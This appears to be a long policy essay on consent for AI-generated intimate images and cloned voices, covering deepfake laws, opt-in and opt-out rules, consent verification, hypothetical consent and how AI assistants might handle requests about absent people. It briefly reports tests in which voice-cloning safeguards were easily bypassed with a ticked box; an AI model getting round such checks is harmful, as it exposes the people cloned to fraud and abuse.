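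Someone with a reasonable excuse has a defence but must prove it, and the government must review the defence's operation within two years.

Countries that criminalise these images differ in what they punish and how severely. In a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, Bailie (2026) notes that only magistrates' courts can try the English offences. In South Korea, creating a sexual deepfake carries up to seven years in prison, and watching one carries up to three. Australia's federal offence covers transmission, and the maximum sentence rises from six years to seven if the offender also made or altered the material.

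Parliament has since extended the law to the makers of the tools. According to Kingsley Napley's summary, the Crime and Policing Act creates a new offence of supplying AI tools whose purpose is to create fake nude or sexualised images. In October 2026 the Home Office published police guidance on this and related offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). Like the EU's rule on intended purpose, the new offence lets investigators start with what a tool is for, before they have to establish whether any particular woman agreed to a picture.

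### Bans, opt-in and opt-out

Most pictures of real people are not intimate, so these laws leave companies to decide how their products treat an ordinary likeness. A company can bar its product from depicting real people at all, limit it to people who have opted in, or let it depict anyone who has not opted out.

The best rule depends on what the picture shows. The table uses hypothetical figures for 100 people, each the subject of one request. For a sexual picture, 90 would object, five of whom have opted out, and ten would agree, four of whom have opted in. For a picture that adds a party hat, five would object, one of whom has opted out, and four of the other 95 have opted in. A false refusal counts as 1 unit. A false permission counts as 20 units for the sexual picture and 1 for the hat.

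| Rule | Loss for a sexual picture | Loss for a party hat |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 10 | 95 |
| Opt-in | 6 | 91 |
| Opt-out | 1,700 | 4 |

An opt-out rule fails for sexual pictures because few people register an objection in advance, often because they have never heard of the product. It also conflicts with the EU's requirement of explicit consent, since silence is not an explicit statement. An opt-out rule does little harm when the system only adds a party hat to someone's picture. Asking everyone first would block almost all of these pictures to spare a few people mild annoyance.

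For sexual pictures, letting people opt in is only slightly better than a ban. If somebody impersonates just one of the 100 people and opts in on her behalf, the loss rises from 6 units to 26, which is worse than under a ban. With these figures, letting people opt in is better only if fewer than one person in 500 is impersonated this way. A company that cannot reliably tell the depicted person from an impostor should choose the ban.

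An opt-in also needs to specify which uses it covers. An actor who lets a video product use his face in comedy sketches has not agreed to appear in a political advertisement or a sex scene. If the product records only that he said yes, it will apply his permission to uses he never considered. Similarly, someone who licenses a clone of her voice for audiobooks may not want strangers to use it for prank calls.

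To apply an opt-out list to uploaded photographs, the product has to recognise everyone on the list, which usually means storing a record of their faces. People who don't want to be depicted must therefore hand over their biometric data. An opt-in list needs the same data, but only from people who want the product to depict them.

### Vague standards and blanket bans

Providers have grounds to complain that "reasonable and adequate" is vague. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the prohibited material, but recital 12 accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Neither gives a number, so it is unclear whether stopping 99 percent of the prohibited pictures, or even 99.99 percent, would be enough. If users ask for a million such pictures in a month, the first rate lets through 10,000 and the second lets through 100.

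A fixed number would have drawbacks too, because companies might stop improving once they reached it and the result would depend on which requests they chose to test. The vagueness also matters little to a company that runs its own generator and blocks all such pictures, if its filters work well. It matters much more to developers who release a model for anyone to download, because they cannot monitor how people use it or correct every copy. Recital 12 says only that corrective measures should be reasonable in view of how the developer released the system. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover misuse of such models, as well as the gateway sites that direct visitors to undressing tools.

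Another objection to blanket bans is that they also stop people from making pictures they want of themselves. Masnick and Moody, for example, object in *nudification*, a series of Techdirt posts, that Minnesota's law against nudification tools applies even if the depicted person consents, and that its definition of intimate parts extends to the inner thigh. Grok's developer, xAI, challenged the law, but a judge ruled against the company in September 2026. According to Masnick, the judge reasoned that the company's injury could not be irreparable if it had waited almost three months to sue. A ruling on that ground does not settle whether the law restricts too much speech.

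As written, the EU's ban is narrower, because it allows consensual pictures and leaves room for medical simulations and virtual fitting rooms. A woman who gives explicit consent can lawfully use a system to see how her body might look after breast reconstruction. But a general-purpose image generator that blocks every realistic nude will refuse her, and its provider has little reason to make an exception. She would need a specialised service that can collect her consent and confirm that she is the person in the photograph.

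## Proof of consent that comes from outside the image

A specialised service could film the woman who wants to see how her body might look after breast reconstruction. She would say on camera which picture she wants, and software would compare her face with the one in the photograph. The service would then have a record of her permission instead of having to guess. Voice-cloning companies, pornography sites and payment networks already ask for records of this kind. How well a record proves consent depends on who made it, what was checked, and whether it covers the use in question.

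### A user's attestation

The simplest record is an attestation, usually a box that the user ticks to state that the depicted person consented. The company checks only that the user ticked it. The box may deter some people, and it gives the company someone to blame if the statement is false, but a user without permission can tick it as easily as anyone else.

In the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 requests to sexualise someone else's photograph lack consent. If the box deterred half of the users without permission and nobody else, 550 requests would remain, and 450 of them, or about 82 percent, would still lack consent.

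The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into Aylo (formerly MindGeek)’s Compliance with PIPEDA* (2024) provides the best evidence on how attestations work in practice. In 2015 a woman's former boyfriend uploaded an intimate video of her to Pornhub and other sites run by the company now called Aylo. The company relied on him to confirm that she had agreed and did not ask her. When it later audited uploaders who did not appear in their own videos, about 70 percent failed to supply the proof of consent they had promised to obtain.

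That figure seems to be based on an estimate an Aylo director gave in an interview, judging by Global News's reporting. It does not mean that 70 percent of the videos were non-consensual, since some performers may have agreed without signing anything, and some uploaders may have lost the forms. But most of these uploaders had made a promise they could not or would not back up.

Aylo also used AI tools and human moderators, who sometimes reviewed 500 or more videos a day, to look for signs that someone had not consented. The regulator found that the absence of such signs did not establish consent, and that relying on the uploader's word was not a reasonable effort to obtain it. Aylo disagreed with the findings.

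### Spoken consent for cloned voices

Voice-cloning companies can ask for better evidence of consent, because the person whose voice they copy can give it aloud. Brookman (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, told a Senate subcommittee that Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, had tested six free or low-cost services by trying to clone an employee's voice from public recordings. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo allowed this after the researchers ticked a box or made a similar statement. Descript and Resemble AI first required the user to speak a specific phrase.

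Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'* reports that the investigation found easily bypassed safeguards at five of the six companies. If so, one of the two companies that asked for a phrase must be among the five, so asking for a phrase is not enough unless software checks it properly. The test used one employee's voice and is more than a year and a half old, so it cannot be used to estimate how often these services fail today.

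At least one of them, Speechify, has changed its procedure since. In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared, alleged that Speechify showed users a script to read but did not properly check the recording, and otherwise relied on a ticked box. In September, Speechify introduced a stricter procedure for developers who build its cloning into their own products. Until then, they had only needed to send the speaker's name and email address as proof of consent.

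Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes how the company now verifies a speaker's consent. The developer enters the speaker's full name, and Speechify returns a single-use phrase that soon expires. The speaker records the phrase aloud. Software transcribes the recording to check the words against the phrase, and compares the voice with the one in the sample. If both match, Speechify keeps the recording as the consent record; otherwise, it refuses to make the clone.

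Speechify gave developers less than its usual 12 months' notice because "cloning a voice without checking the speaker agreed is a safety liability". But clones that already existed still work, including any made with only a name and an email address as proof of consent. The guide covers only the developer version, so it does not show whether Speechify fixed the consumer products in the complaint.

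This kind of check can establish that the owner of the voice recently said certain words. The fresh phrase ties the recording to one request. *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, demonstrates a "voice consent gate". It recommends that the speaker record a new sentence each time, directly into a microphone, and that the sentence name the cloning model. Hugging Face concedes that synthetic speech might pass the gate. Microsoft also requires a recorded statement, to confirm that the speaker is the person in the training data. Services that make video avatars often ask for a filmed statement so that they can compare the face as well.

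Even an imperfect check can be far more informative than a ticked box. Suppose that half of 1,000 requests to clone another person's voice lack consent. If the spoken check rejects 98 percent of the requests without consent and 5 percent of those with it, 10 requests without consent and 475 with consent pass. Of the requests that pass, about 2 percent lack consent, down from 50 percent before the check and below the 4.8 percent threshold from the earlier 20-to-1 ratio. These rates are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that everyone who reads the phrase means it and understands what will happen to the clone.

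Spoken-consent checks sometimes reject genuine speakers. Runway, which makes AI video and audio tools, advises users whose recordings it keeps rejecting to use the same microphone, tone and pacing for both recordings. Most of these speakers can try again in a quieter room. But a woman who has lost her voice to illness and wants to restore it from old recordings cannot read a phrase aloud, and a family that wants to hear a dead grandfather's voice again cannot provide his spoken consent. A company that accepts only spoken consent will refuse both requests, although the woman could consent in writing.

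Speakers also need to understand what they are reading. Vyond, a video software company, accepts consent statements only in English, so someone who speaks little English could read the statement correctly without knowing what it permits. OpenAI provides its consent phrase in 16 languages.

### Identity documents and releases on adult sites

Payment companies, which can cut off payments to adult websites, have pushed them to keep records. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard suspended payments to Pornhub. The following year Mastercard announced that adult sites would need documented consent, proof of age and identity for everyone who appears or uploads, and a review of all content before publication. According to a summary on the website Melon Farmers, Visa has a similar rule that requires written consent and makes uploaders keep records for everyone in a video.

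These rules leave much of the verification to the uploader. *FSC Guidance on the New MasterCard Regs*, from the American adult industry's trade association, the Free Speech Coalition, explains that the site must verify the account holder's age and identity, and the account holder must verify the age and consent of the other performers. A site that does only this has good evidence about the account holder but only an attestation about everyone else. Aylo's audits tested a very similar arrangement, and most uploaders failed.

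Aylo told Global News that it now verifies the government-issued ID of everyone who appears in uploads. This is a stricter check, but ID proves only a person's identity and age. A performer who showed her ID for one video may have refused to let anyone publish the next one.

In March 2025, Canada's privacy commissioner applied for a court order that would require Aylo, the operator of Pornhub, to obtain consent directly from everyone who appears in its videos (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner seeks Federal Court order requiring Pornhub operator to comply*, 2025). According to Irving's *Federal Court to determine whether third party consents violate PIPEDA* (2025), the dispute is about whether a site may rely on attestations from uploaders and other third parties.

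Requiring direct consent would probably have stopped the former boyfriend's upload, because the site would have had to hear from the woman before publishing it. The regulator also recommended that Aylo delete everything it had collected without such consent. That would remove many videos whose performers had agreed but can no longer be reached. This may be worth accepting for intimate videos, but performers who still earn money from them would lose that income.

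In September 2025 the FTC (2025) and the state of Utah acted on different grounds, accusing Aylo of deceiving users about its efforts against child abuse material and non-consensual content. The settlement requires Aylo to run a programme that prevents such content from appearing on its sites. Aylo also agreed to a $5 million penalty, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Division of Consumer Protection and FTC Secure Landmark Settlement with Aylo* (2025).

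Strict record-keeping requirements also burden people who publish videos of themselves. The ACLU's *How Mastercard is Endangering Sex Workers* argues that the payment rules damage sex workers' livelihoods, especially those of Black, immigrant and transgender workers, and do not make sites safer. The damage to livelihoods is plausible, because people without valid ID, or with ID in a former name, will find it harder to pass an identity check. Whether the rules make sites safer depends on how sites apply them. A form that nobody inspects adds work for honest performers and protects almost no one, but contacting each performer before publication could prevent some abuse.

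### Registers of pictures that people object to

StopNCII, a free service from the charity that runs Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, records objections. A person who fears that a picture of her will spread selects it on her own phone or computer. Software on the device calculates the picture's perceptual hash, and only the hash leaves the device. Participating companies compare it with what their users upload and decide under their own rules what to do about a match.

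The woman in the running example could register the photograph before her former partner posted it. But registering a picture requires a copy of it, which the victim of a hidden camera usually does not have. No one can register a synthetic image before it exists, and companies outside the scheme do not check for registered images.

A match is good evidence that somebody objected to the picture, although the service takes the user's word that she is the person in it. The lack of a match is almost no evidence of consent, as with any list of reported pictures.

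Accidental matches can also be a problem on large platforms. Suppose a company checks 100 million uploads a day, 50 of them are registered pictures, and one in a million of the others matches by accident. About 150 uploads would match each day, and two thirds of those matches would be wrong. A moderator could dismiss a match that was clearly a sunset, but could not compare an intimate picture with the original, because StopNCII never received it.

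Qin and colleagues (2024) found too little public detail about how StopNCII works to assess its risks, and cited research in which attackers partly reconstructed images from perceptual hashes. Only three of their 52 participants had heard of fingerprinting. When the interviewers explained it, a few liked the idea of finding leaked pictures more easily, but others worried that somebody could trace a fingerprint back to them. A few thought that finding a picture would help little if the platform refused to remove it.

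### Signed records of how a file was made

Some cameras and editing programs can attach a signed history to a file, using a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The history can list the device or program, the date and any edits. The software calculates a cryptographic hash of the content, which changes if someone alters a single pixel, and signs the hash and the history together. Anyone who receives the file can recalculate the hash and check the signature.

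If both are correct, the signer vouched for that history and nobody has changed the content since. The signer could still have made a false statement, and the history does not usually record whether the depicted person gave permission. If the former partner's phone signed the photograph when he took it, his upload and the woman's would carry the same valid history.

The standard also lets developers add their own kinds of statement, so a file could in principle carry a signed permission from the sender that names the recipient and the permitted use. But many services remove such data when users upload a file, and most files never had any, so a missing history is not suspicious.

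### What people who share intimate pictures use and want

People who remove hidden data, such as the time and location, from their pictures to protect themselves can also remove a signed history. Six participants in the study by Qin and colleagues removed such data, and they generally wanted platforms to do so automatically.

Participants mostly tried to limit what recipients could do. Three fifths used messages that expire, and about half asked recipients not to share or store a picture. Half left out faces, tattoos and other identifying features. A third used alerts that tell the sender when someone takes a screenshot. These proportions are rough, partly because the interviewers asked about certain features by name, but people seem to have put much more effort into controlling recipients than into documenting what they had agreed to.

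Some of these protections also express the limits of a permission. One participant saw an expiring message as a clear request not to keep the picture. On Dougherty's view this would communicate a limit, but the app stores the expiry setting separately from the image, so a saved copy loses it. Other participants wrote the recipient's name on the picture. If a moderation classifier found "for Daniel" written across a photograph on a stranger's account, the image itself would contain part of the permission. That would be a good reason to review the post, but the woman might have told Daniel that he could share the picture, and participants knew that people can alter such marks.

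Participants used over 40 services, and around half sent pictures in the app where they were already talking. Qin and colleagues checked eight popular platforms for the features participants had asked for, and none fully provided all of them. Participants suggested a preset "intimate picture mode", expiry dates for individual messages, and an image search that would alert them if their pictures appeared elsewhere.

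One person proposed that a messaging app store pictures only after both people agree to it in a guided exchange. Of all the suggestions, this comes closest to a consent record, and it improves on a checkbox at upload because the depicted person answers for herself. However, her agreement would cover only storing the picture, not posting it.

Disappearing messages can destroy evidence too. A woman who wants to prove she told her partner to keep a picture private may need the conversation the app deleted. One participant suggested that unsending a message should delete it only for the recipient, so the sender keeps her evidence.

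### A valid record for the wrong use

Suppose an actor agrees to let a production company clone her voice and use the clone for one year in a museum's audio guide. The company uses OpenAI, which offers this kind of cloning only to eligible customers. The actor records OpenAI's standard phrase, stating that she owns the voice and "I consent to OpenAI using this voice to create a synthetic voice ...". The words are correct and her voice matches the sample, so OpenAI creates the clone. She is under no pressure and means what she says.

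Two years later, the production company uses the clone in an advertisement for a betting firm.

| Part of the permission | What the actor agreed to | What the recording covers | What the advertisement needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave it | The actor | The owner of the voice | The actor |
| To whom | The production company, for the museum | OpenAI | The production company, for the betting firm |
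| For which act | Narrating an audio guide | Creating a synthetic voice | Advertising bets |
| For how long | One year | No period given | Use after two years |
| Still in force | Until the year ends | No information | Yes |

If someone checked the recording again, it would pass, because it is genuine and she did consent to the clone. But the permission for the museum has expired and never covered advertising. Those limits are in her contract with the production company, and the voice generator does not receive that contract. The production company might also make a second, livelier clone without a new consent statement, since OpenAI lets customers reuse a consent recording when the same actor makes several attempts.

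OpenAI's phrase is enough to let the company build the voice, which appears to be its purpose. To cover a particular use, the actor would have to say something like "for the museum's audio guide, until June 2027". The generator could then disable the clone after that date and flag an unrelated script, such as one about betting odds. Vyond's statement already includes a limit, because the speaker agrees to a copy of her voice "which only I will have access to". If her manager used the clone, the recording would show that she had not permitted it.

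### Pressure and withdrawal

The woman in the Canadian case said she had felt pressured to make the video and her boyfriend had told her he would keep it private. If he had also got her to sign a release that evening, a website could have confirmed her name, age and signature without finding out that the permission was invalid. Similarly, software that matches a voice to a phrase can confirm that she read the words, but not that she was free to refuse.

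A site could reduce this risk by writing to her privately to ask again a few days later, when the person who pressured her might not be in the room. This is another advantage of direct consent over a form that the uploader supplies. The second message would not help a woman who still lives with a controlling partner and expects him to read her messages.

Withdrawn consent is easier to handle when a company controls what it made. According to OpenAI's guide, requests that use a deleted or revoked voice fail, so a company can stop a clone from producing new speech. Recordings that customers have already made still exist, though. Copies of a video are much harder to recall. The Canadian complainant hired a takedown service that requested the removal of more than 700 copies of her images from more than 80 websites.

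Selling a picture further complicates withdrawing consent. One of Qin's participants offered a client a refund if he deleted what he had bought, but he did not delete it. Payment rules provide a limited remedy on adult sites. Segpay, a payment processor, says that sites must act on takedown requests within seven days, and that a neutral mediator steps in if a site refuses. A mediator may be useful when a performer has taken money for a video and later wants it removed, because the buyer also has a claim.

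### The privacy cost

A performer may have to give a pornography site her legal name and a copy of her passport to prove that she agreed to a video. Many sex workers keep their work secret from relatives or other employers, so a leak of these records could cause some of the harm the check was meant to prevent. *Porn giant Aylo hit with FTC, Utah order* (Swift, 2025) reports that the case against Aylo included failures to keep personal age-verification data safe.

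Consent recordings carry a similar risk. Hugging Face points out that some systems can clone a voice from a single sentence, including the sentence in which the speaker consents. A company that keeps thousands of these recordings, each with a name attached, therefore holds material that a fraudster could use to clone the speakers' voices.

Companies can collect less personal information. A separate service could examine the passport and tell the site only that the performer is an adult and matches the person in the video. The site could also delete the document after the check, although it would then have less evidence if she later denied having agreed. The Canadian regulator investigated the complaint through the woman's lawyers, without collecting her intimate images.

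For an intimate video or a cloned voice, some loss of privacy is usually worth accepting because a false permission can do so much harm. Brightening a hiking group's photograph does not justify collecting everyone's passport.

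## How an AI assistant should act when the person cannot be asked

Most people who give a photograph to an AI assistant have no record of consent, and the assistant cannot contact the people in the picture. It could still guess whether they would consent. A language model might guess well after reading a long conversation about someone, so it matters whether a good guess is enough.

### What someone would have said

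Hypothetical consent is the permission a person would have given if asked. The usual example is a patient who arrives at a hospital unconscious and needs a blood transfusion. She cannot agree to it, but she surely would if she were awake, and most people think the doctors may go ahead.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, discusses two reasons to doubt that hypothetical consent makes any moral difference. One comes from Ronald Dworkin's criticism of John Rawls's use of an imaginary contract in political philosophy. People change what others may do by using their power to permit it, and an unused power changes nothing. Dworkin concluded that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement, even a weak one. Enoch compares relying on it to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water in other circumstances.

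The other doubt is that hypothetical consent adds nothing. The patient would have agreed because she wants to live, and that wish already seems a good enough reason to treat her. Enoch replies that her particular reason may not matter. She might fear death, trust doctors or want to finish a philosophy paper, and in each case the transfusion would be permissible because she would have said yes. He also imagines a second patient, a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids transfusions. She is also unconscious and has as much to gain from surviving, but there is clearly some moral difference between treating her and treating the first patient.

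Enoch defends hypothetical consent only up to a point. He separates two concerns about autonomy. Sovereignty is about who makes the decision, and nonalienation is about whether what happens to a person fits the commitments that matter most to her. Hypothetical consent can help with nonalienation but not with sovereignty, because somebody else has still made the decision.

Both concerns apply to pictures. If a user asks for an edit that removes a colleague's hijab, her evident commitment is a strong reason to refuse, as it is with the Christian Scientist. Deciding who may see an intimate photograph is mainly a matter of sovereignty. Suppose a man could predict perfectly which of his girlfriend's photographs she would eventually publish. She could still reasonably be furious if he published them first.

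The choice of hypothetical question also matters. Enoch thinks "would she agree if she were conscious?" is easier to defend than "would she agree if she were rational?", because the second question may be about whether there are good reasons to agree. A user who writes that a woman would allow the picture "if she weren't so uptight" is likewise basing his guess on his own opinion of what she should want.

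Hurd and Alexander hold that consent is a state of mind, so they could not treat such a guess as consent either. A prediction of what she would decide if asked is different from evidence that she has already decided.

Doctors also have the excuse that waiting could kill the patient, but image requests usually aren't that urgent. The friend in the running example was in no hurry and could have asked the woman himself.

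### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

When a patient cannot decide, doctors often turn to a surrogate, usually a relative. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* explains that under the standard of substituted judgement, the surrogate follows any instructions the patient left and otherwise predicts what the patient would have decided. The main alternative is to choose whatever is best for the patient.

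Researchers have tested these predictions by asking patients whether they would want a treatment, such as a ventilator, in an imagined illness, and separately asking each patient's surrogate to predict the answer. Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies in 2006. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that the studies covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers, and that more than 90 percent of the scenarios involved treatment to save or prolong the patient's life.

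The surrogates correctly predicted the patient's wishes 68 percent of the time, according to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*. They did better on scenarios about the patient's current health (79 percent) than on those about dementia (58 percent). One-off informal conversations about the patient's wishes did not improve their predictions.

*I Wish I Knew*, a study of older adults and their partners, cites research in which such conversations only made surrogates less likely to say that they did not know. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review, is more encouraging. It reports a median agreement of 71 percent (range 33 to 100 percent) and includes a 1994 study that linked earlier discussions to better predictions. Still, if talking can make people more confident without making them more accurate, an assistant should not give much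 weight to a user's claim that he knows exactly how his girlfriend feels about a picture.

A high score can also be misleading. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered imaginary strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice 96 percent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it. Across the study's four scenarios, agreement was between −0.02 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

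An assistant that guesses most people's wishes correctly could fail in the same way. Its predictions are supposed to protect the few people who would object to a common edit, but if it assumes that everyone is typical, those are the people it is least likely to identify.

For sexual pictures, an assistant's predictions would have to be very accurate. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 90 percent of the people in requests to sexualise someone else's photograph would object. If the assistant predicted their answers as well as the surrogates in the 2006 review, and was equally accurate about those who would agree and those who would object, then when it predicted that a woman would agree, there would still be an 81 percent chance that she would object. To bring this below the 4.8 percent threshold used earlier, the assistant would have to be about 99.5 percent accurate.

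Doctors also have a better reason than an AI assistant to accept imperfect predictions. Somebody has to decide for an unconscious patient, because withholding treatment affects her too, but a person is no worse off if an assistant declines to make a picture of her. And doctors expect a surrogate to act for the patient, whereas a user who predicts that a woman would agree to a picture usually wants the picture himself.

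### Software that predicts preferences

Bioethicists have proposed using software called a patient preference predictor to estimate what a patient would want, for example from the choices of similar people. In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, in which a language model would learn from the patient's own writing and other records. They argued that it could be more accurate than relatives and relieve them of some of the burden of deciding. Critics of predictors worry that a statistical forecast bypasses the patient's own reasons. Training the model on the patient's own words partly addresses that worry, but the patient still has not considered the specific decision being made.

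*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that 21 of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed supported using such predictors. The other five said they would not use one because they decided by the patient's best interests. A recurring view was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care or that the software would be biased against minority groups.

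This attitude is common among surrogates. The life-story paper cites a study of mostly white, educated American women in which 78 percent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Even an accurate predictor might therefore change fewer decisions than its designers hope.

A personalised predictor would be a bad way to decide about photographs. To learn what the depicted person thinks, it would need her messages, posts and perhaps other pictures, and collecting these would itself invade her privacy.

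A predicted preference is more useful as a reason to hold back than to go ahead. An assistant can decline a moderately harmful request if the evidence suggests that someone would object, even without being sure. A prediction that the person would agree can support going ahead only when a mistake would hardly matter. Enoch credits Dougherty with the example of gently touching a sleeping train passenger to wake him at the last stop, on the plausible guess that he would agree. Enoch suggests that hypothetical consent in such a case may serve only as evidence that the act is acceptable. Brightening a group photograph is similar. The edit can be acceptable even though nobody in the group has given permission that they could limit or withdraw.

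### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. These documents cover many subjects besides photographs, but they affect how much the wishes of an absent person count.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's fixed rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Quoted text, images and other attachments have no authority by default. This is a sensible protection against commands hidden in web pages, but it also applies to a message from the user's friend that reads "please don't show this to anyone". The assistant does not have to obey that request, but it should still treat it as evidence of what the friend wants, and therefore of the harm that sharing the message could do.

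OpenAI has since replaced that version. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions do not cover a situation. The new version has five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social norms. The depicted person is one of those affected even though she has given no instructions, so these values protect her more obviously than the ranking alone.

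The values still leave much to interpretation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of its examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A request to clone a dead mother's voice would teach a model more than a request to undress an acquaintance, where nearly every consideration favors refusal.

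The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on weighing considerations than on ranking them, including how likely, severe and reversible a harm is and whether it falls only on people who have consented to it. Because Claude usually cannot verify who it is talking to, Anthropic asks it to imagine the range of people who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response to the whole group. This is close to the base-rate reasoning described earlier. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming bad intent on thin evidence.

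OpenAI and Anthropic both presume that the model should help. They differ mainly in how the model decides to make an exception. OpenAI's ranking makes it clearer whose instructions count, whereas Anthropic's list of considerations gives the model more direct guidance on how to treat a person who has given no instructions. OpenAI's new values narrow this difference.

Usage policies tell customers what they may do. In its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, OpenAI writes that it assumes "the very best of our users", that people who break its rules may lose access, and that the rules do not replace users' legal and ethical obligations. This is a fair way to treat most customers, but if a user makes a sexual picture of someone against her wishes, closing his account afterwards does not remove the picture from his computer. The assistant therefore cannot leave everything to the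 policy.

### How models behave in tests

These documents describe intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and concludes that people can only find out how well the models follow it by using them.

*Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (Lai, 2025) tested four models in April and May 2025 with 20 requests for romantic or sexual role-play, ranging from a sunset date to graphic descriptions of sex. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20. GPT-4o wrote romantic scenes but steered away from more explicit ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused the most graphic requests. DeepSeek-V3 was inconsistent, sometimes promising to stay respectful and then writing sexual content in the same reply. The four models' replies to one mildly suggestive request scored 0, 1, 4 and 4 on a scale from 0 (outright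 refusal) to 4 (sexual activity).

The models are old now, and 20 prompts are too few for precise comparisons. Several prompts were requests for the model to play "my girlfriend Amy", who could be a fictional character or a real woman with no part in the conversation. Lai scored how far each model went along with the role-play and how sexual its reply was. A model could therefore get the same score whether or not it took into account that Amy might be real.

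Of the studies described earlier, *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* varied the consent history, and Consumer Reports tested voice cloning, though on specialised services rather than general assistants. A stricter test would send assistants pairs of requests that differ in one fact. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a friend's messages and then for a public post about them, with the friend's plea for secrecy included in only one version. A good assistant would write the summary in both versions but change its answer about the post.

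### A procedure for requests about absent people

An assistant could handle these requests by considering the act the user wants, the harm if consent is missing, whether that harm is reversible, what people in that setting ordinarily accept, and whether a narrower action would serve the user. Each part of this proposal needs a defence.

The assistant should begin with what the user wants done, because people consent to acts, not files. An assistant that looks only at the attachment will refuse to advise a victim because her picture is sexual, and might help a harasser because the person in the photograph he wants to post is fully clothed. The act includes the intended audience if the user mentions one, so translating a letter for its recipient is different from translating it for a newspaper.

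**The harm if consent is missing.** The assistant cannot see whether the person agreed, but it can often judge how bad the act would be if they had not. It should assess this harm first, because the harm determines how much evidence of consent it needs under the threshold rule given earlier. If the harm would be trivial, the assistant can help without working out what everyone in the picture thinks.

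**Reversibility.** An assistant should consider whether a mistake could be undone, as well as how severe it would be. A user can delete an unflattering edit before anyone else sees it, but cannot reliably recall a message that the assistant has sent to 200 colleagues. Since September 2025, OpenAI has told its models to prefer reversible approaches and to minimise and disclose irreversible actions (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). This is a good reason for an assistant to draft a message and let the user send it, since the user can check with the other person first. But a nude picture is not safe to produce even as a draft, because the user could save it at once.

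Guests at a wedding usually expect others to crop and share ordinary photographs of them, and people who send a long email expect the recipient to have help understanding it. These norms are not consent, but they give the assistant a reasonable estimate of how many people would mind. The relevant norms are those of the people in the picture, at the time and place of the original exchange, so on a forum where men trade photographs of former girlfriends, the members' acceptance of the practice is irrelevant. A known objection from the person depicted outweighs any norm.

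The assistant should look for a narrower action that gives the user most of what he wants with less risk to the absent person, such as blurring one face, leaving out a name or explaining a message without quoting it. This works best when consent is uncertain, because it reduces the harm of a wrong guess in either direction. The assistant should tell the user what it changed, because otherwise he may rely on something he did not ask for.

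An assistant should not rely on an ordinary norm or a user's assurance alone to justify an act with severe and irreversible effects. It also need not search for alternatives to avoid a very small chance of mild annoyance.

### Five requests

When a user asks for a brighter group photograph, the assistant should make the edit, as in the earlier example of the hikers. Asking whether everyone in the group agreed would annoy people more than the edit would.

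An assistant should refuse a request to undress an acquaintance in a picture, whatever the user says about her permission. If she has not agreed, the harm could be severe, and the user could keep the result permanently. No social norm permits it, and a less revealing sexual picture would be a lesser form of the same wrong. The assistant should still refuse if the user provides a screenshot in which she appears to agree, because a general assistant cannot check it. The legal bans described earlier often support refusal too. If the user says the picture is of herself, the assistant still cannot verify this, but it can suggest a service that collects and checks consent.

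The third user attaches an intimate picture, says that it shows her and that a former partner posted it, and asks what to do. Although the picture is the most alarming part of the conversation, her request is one of the least risky, and the assistant does not need to establish that she is the woman in it. If she is lying, she learns how to report a picture, which could do little harm unless she files a false report. Refusing could leave her alone with an urgent problem if her account is true.

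The assistant can help her record where the picture appears, write a removal request and find a helpline or StopNCII. It does not need to describe her body, or to enhance or reproduce the picture. The removal request should contain only what she knows to be true, because it is her statement. If the person in the picture might be under 18, the assistant should not handle the image any further and should direct the user to a child protection hotline.

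Someone who asks for a summary of a friend's messages has usually read or at least received them, so the assistant should write the summary even if the messages are embarrassing. If the friend asked the user not to show anyone, the assistant should be careful about what it helps the user do with the messages next. The friend might not have wanted an AI company to process the messages either, but the user has already pasted them, and refusing to summarize them would not undo that.

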